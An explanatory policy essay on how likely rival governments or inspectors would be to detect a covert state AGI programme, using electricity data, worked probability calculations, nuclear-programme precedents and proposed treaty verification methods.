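Electricity data would not settle every case, so Parshall also estimated how many buildings inspectors would have to visit for a 95% chance of finding at least one site. In many scenarios the answer was about 30,000 a year, roughly as many visits as American workplace safety inspectors make. He aimed for discovery within two years because hidden computing loses its value over time. If a training run takes too long, a later run with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake it. The longest run worth starting lasts

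*T* = 1 / (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates, in logarithms, of computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Parshall assumed a treaty that slowed these to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which gives *T* of about two years. At today's rates for chips and algorithms, *T* would be less than nine months even if spending did not grow. Without a treaty, observers would therefore have much less time to find a programme before it had got what it wanted from its chips.

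Parshall was mainly concerned with private groups. His method would work much less well against a state, because a government running its own programme could order the utilities to keep quiet. A foreign intelligence service would have to obtain the grid data secretly.

The most direct estimates for a state programme come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and thinks that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

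A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate of how much compute China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The group was 80% confident that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate, before allowing for the chance of detection, was 1.5 million H100 equivalents, almost as much as Google DeepMind was using at the end of 2025. The percentage is small only because the scenario is set in a future with far more chips.

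The AI Futures Project estimated a less than 10% chance that a covert project would both stay undetected and progress fast enough. The chance of just staying undetected could be much higher. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Its figures also assume that the American government carries out the plan competently, with inspectors in place and access to chip companies' customer records. Without those conditions, a state could probably hide more.

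### Combining the chances

There seem to be no measured detection rates for secret AI programmes, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in any one year a foreign intelligence service has a 20% chance of discovering a programme through its chips, 15% through its power and buildings, 15% through its people and 10% through intercepted messages. If these signals are independent, the chance that the service misses all four in a year is

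0.80 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.52.

The chance of missing them for three years in a row is 0.52³, or 14%, so the chance of detecting them within three years is 86%.

In reality the signals would be correlated. A government that watches its staff closely is probably careful about everything else too, and an intelligence service with poor sources in a country may miss several signals for the same reason. Suppose half of all secret programmes are careless and half are disciplined. Each chance is 1.8 times the figure above for a careless programme and 0.2 times for a disciplined one, so the averages stay the same. Within three years the service would find 98% of the careless programmes but only 31% of the disciplined ones, or 64% overall.

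| Assumption | Chance of detection within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| All signals and all years are independent | 48% | 86% |
| Half of programmes are careless and half disciplined | 42% | 64% |
| All signals depend on one kind of mistake, with a new chance of it each year | 20% | 49% |
| All signals depend on one mistake, which the programme makes in the first year or never | 20% | 20% |

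Correlation between signals also affects what observers should conclude if they find nothing. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance that a rival has a secret programme at 10%, then sees no sign of one for three years. If the signals are independent, the estimate should fall to about 1.5%. With the mixture of careless and disciplined programmes, it should fall only to about 3.8%. If a programme exists in that second case, it is 97% likely to be disciplined, and another year without signs would do little to rule it out.

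### The case that secrecy would fail

A programme that aimed to lead the field would be very hard to hide. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, about a third of all the compute in China, implies that the country had around 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. A secret programme as large as OpenAI's would have taken almost nine tenths of that total. Chinese AI companies could not have given up so many chips without their staff, customers and foreign competitors noticing. China has more compute now, but so do the American companies it would have to match.

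Such a programme would also have to keep growing, or it would soon fall behind companies such as OpenAI, whose power capacity roughly tripled in 2025. Even if observers missed it at first, it would need new buildings, suppliers and staff every year, each of which would give them another chance to detect it.

Rival governments have good reason to look for a secret AGI programme. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has recommended that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but also flood the world with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important. A project with thousands of staff has many potential sources, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes people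 as the part of any secure project most likely to leak secrets.

### The case that it could hold

A government could use a well-known data centre instead of hiding one. As at Colossus 1, the site could look the same from above whoever was using the chips. Parshall notes that a site's electricity meter readings can distinguish training from other uses, but they would not show whose model was being trained. Outsiders would have to learn that from contracts, payments or people. An American programme would probably take this form, since a few American companies own most of the world's AI compute and several already do classified work.

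Strider found that 88 of 856 organisations involved in building AI data centres in China had ties to the military, the defence industry or bodies under US sanctions. The company, which sells intelligence about such risks, took this to suggest that the construction had a military purpose from the start. The inference is weak, because one organisation in ten having at least one such tie is little evidence of how the chips are used. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* has more direct evidence, from thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years, though these leave out secret purchases.

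People can also suspect a secret programme on little evidence. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* considers whether a huge military complex near Beijing could contain an AI data centre. Its author, who was not a specialist, found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but added that China would try to hide any evidence if it were committed to such a programme. Satellite images cannot rule out a programme if missing evidence is treated as a sign of concealment.

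If the compute needed for the same work keeps falling about sixfold a year, then two years from now a government willing to stay behind the leaders could use less than 3 megawatts to do what takes 100 megawatts today. A site that small would be well below the size that satellites reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to become unworkable before the other parts of an international agreement do, because smaller sites leave fewer traces and look more like ordinary buildings.

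Baker and colleagues point out that a programme may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of disclosing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them discloses it within three years is 78% with 500 people and 14% with 50. Some staff would still have to build and maintain the data centres, but they would not need to know what the computers were for.

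A government might also admit that it has an AI programme and hide only how good its models are. Outsiders would then learn very little from finding the buildings. American officials knew in the 1940s that the Soviet Union was working on an atomic bomb, but they misjudged how close it was. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for that test.

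### How often observers found secret nuclear programmes

Secret nuclear programmes are the closest precedent, and outsiders have a mixed record of finding them. When the air war against Iraq began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites, but after the war United Nations inspectors found more than twenty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had been inspecting Iraq's declared sites all along.

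Syria began building a secret reactor in about 2001. Israel obtained photographs from inside it in 2007 and bombed it that September. An Iranian exile group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, while Iran was still building it. American, British and French leaders announced in 2009 that Iran had a second plant, near Qom, which their intelligence agencies had been watching for years. The public learned of each Iranian plant when someone who knew about it chose to disclose it.

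Intelligence services have also reported programmes that did not exist. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because most of its intelligence agencies wrongly believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. A false alarm about AI could likewise lead a country to attack a rival or speed up its own work. A detection rate calculated from known cases may also be too high, because those cases exclude any programme that nobody found. South Africa's nuclear bombs became public knowledge in 1993 because its president announced them, after the country had dismantled them.

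In some ways, a secret AI programme is easier to detect than a secret nuclear weapons programme. A frontier training site uses far more electricity than a modern uranium enrichment plant. Nuclear weapons also remain useful for decades, so a country can build a few and stop, while a hidden stock of AI chips soon becomes outdated.

Other differences make AI harder to detect. Inspectors can wipe a surface and find particles of enriched uranium years after enrichment ended, and a nuclear test shakes the ground and may release radioactive material. A finished training run leaves nothing comparable outside the computers, and the resulting model can fit on a few drives. Enriched uranium also has few legitimate uses, whereas millions of AI chips are used for ordinary commercial purposes.

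### What inspectors could add

The IAEA has the right to inspect nuclear sites in most countries, but no international body has such powers over AI. Baker and colleagues note that even the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. They describe six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Researchers have yet to build or properly test many of the technical methods, so the three that rely on people are closest to ready. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, since a determined state could get around them.

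Most of the devices would go into data centres that a country had declared, so undeclared data centres would remain a problem. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that it would be a significant challenge to show that no party was running a secret project on undeclared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible checks and groups those aimed at covert projects separately.

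Whistleblowers could also report undeclared sites if they had a safe way to reach the inspectors. Baker and colleagues propose that governments send AI staff on regular visits to a building the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody outside could tell who had talked. A government would presumably not send the staff of a secret programme, but some of the people it did send might know of colleagues who had been left out.
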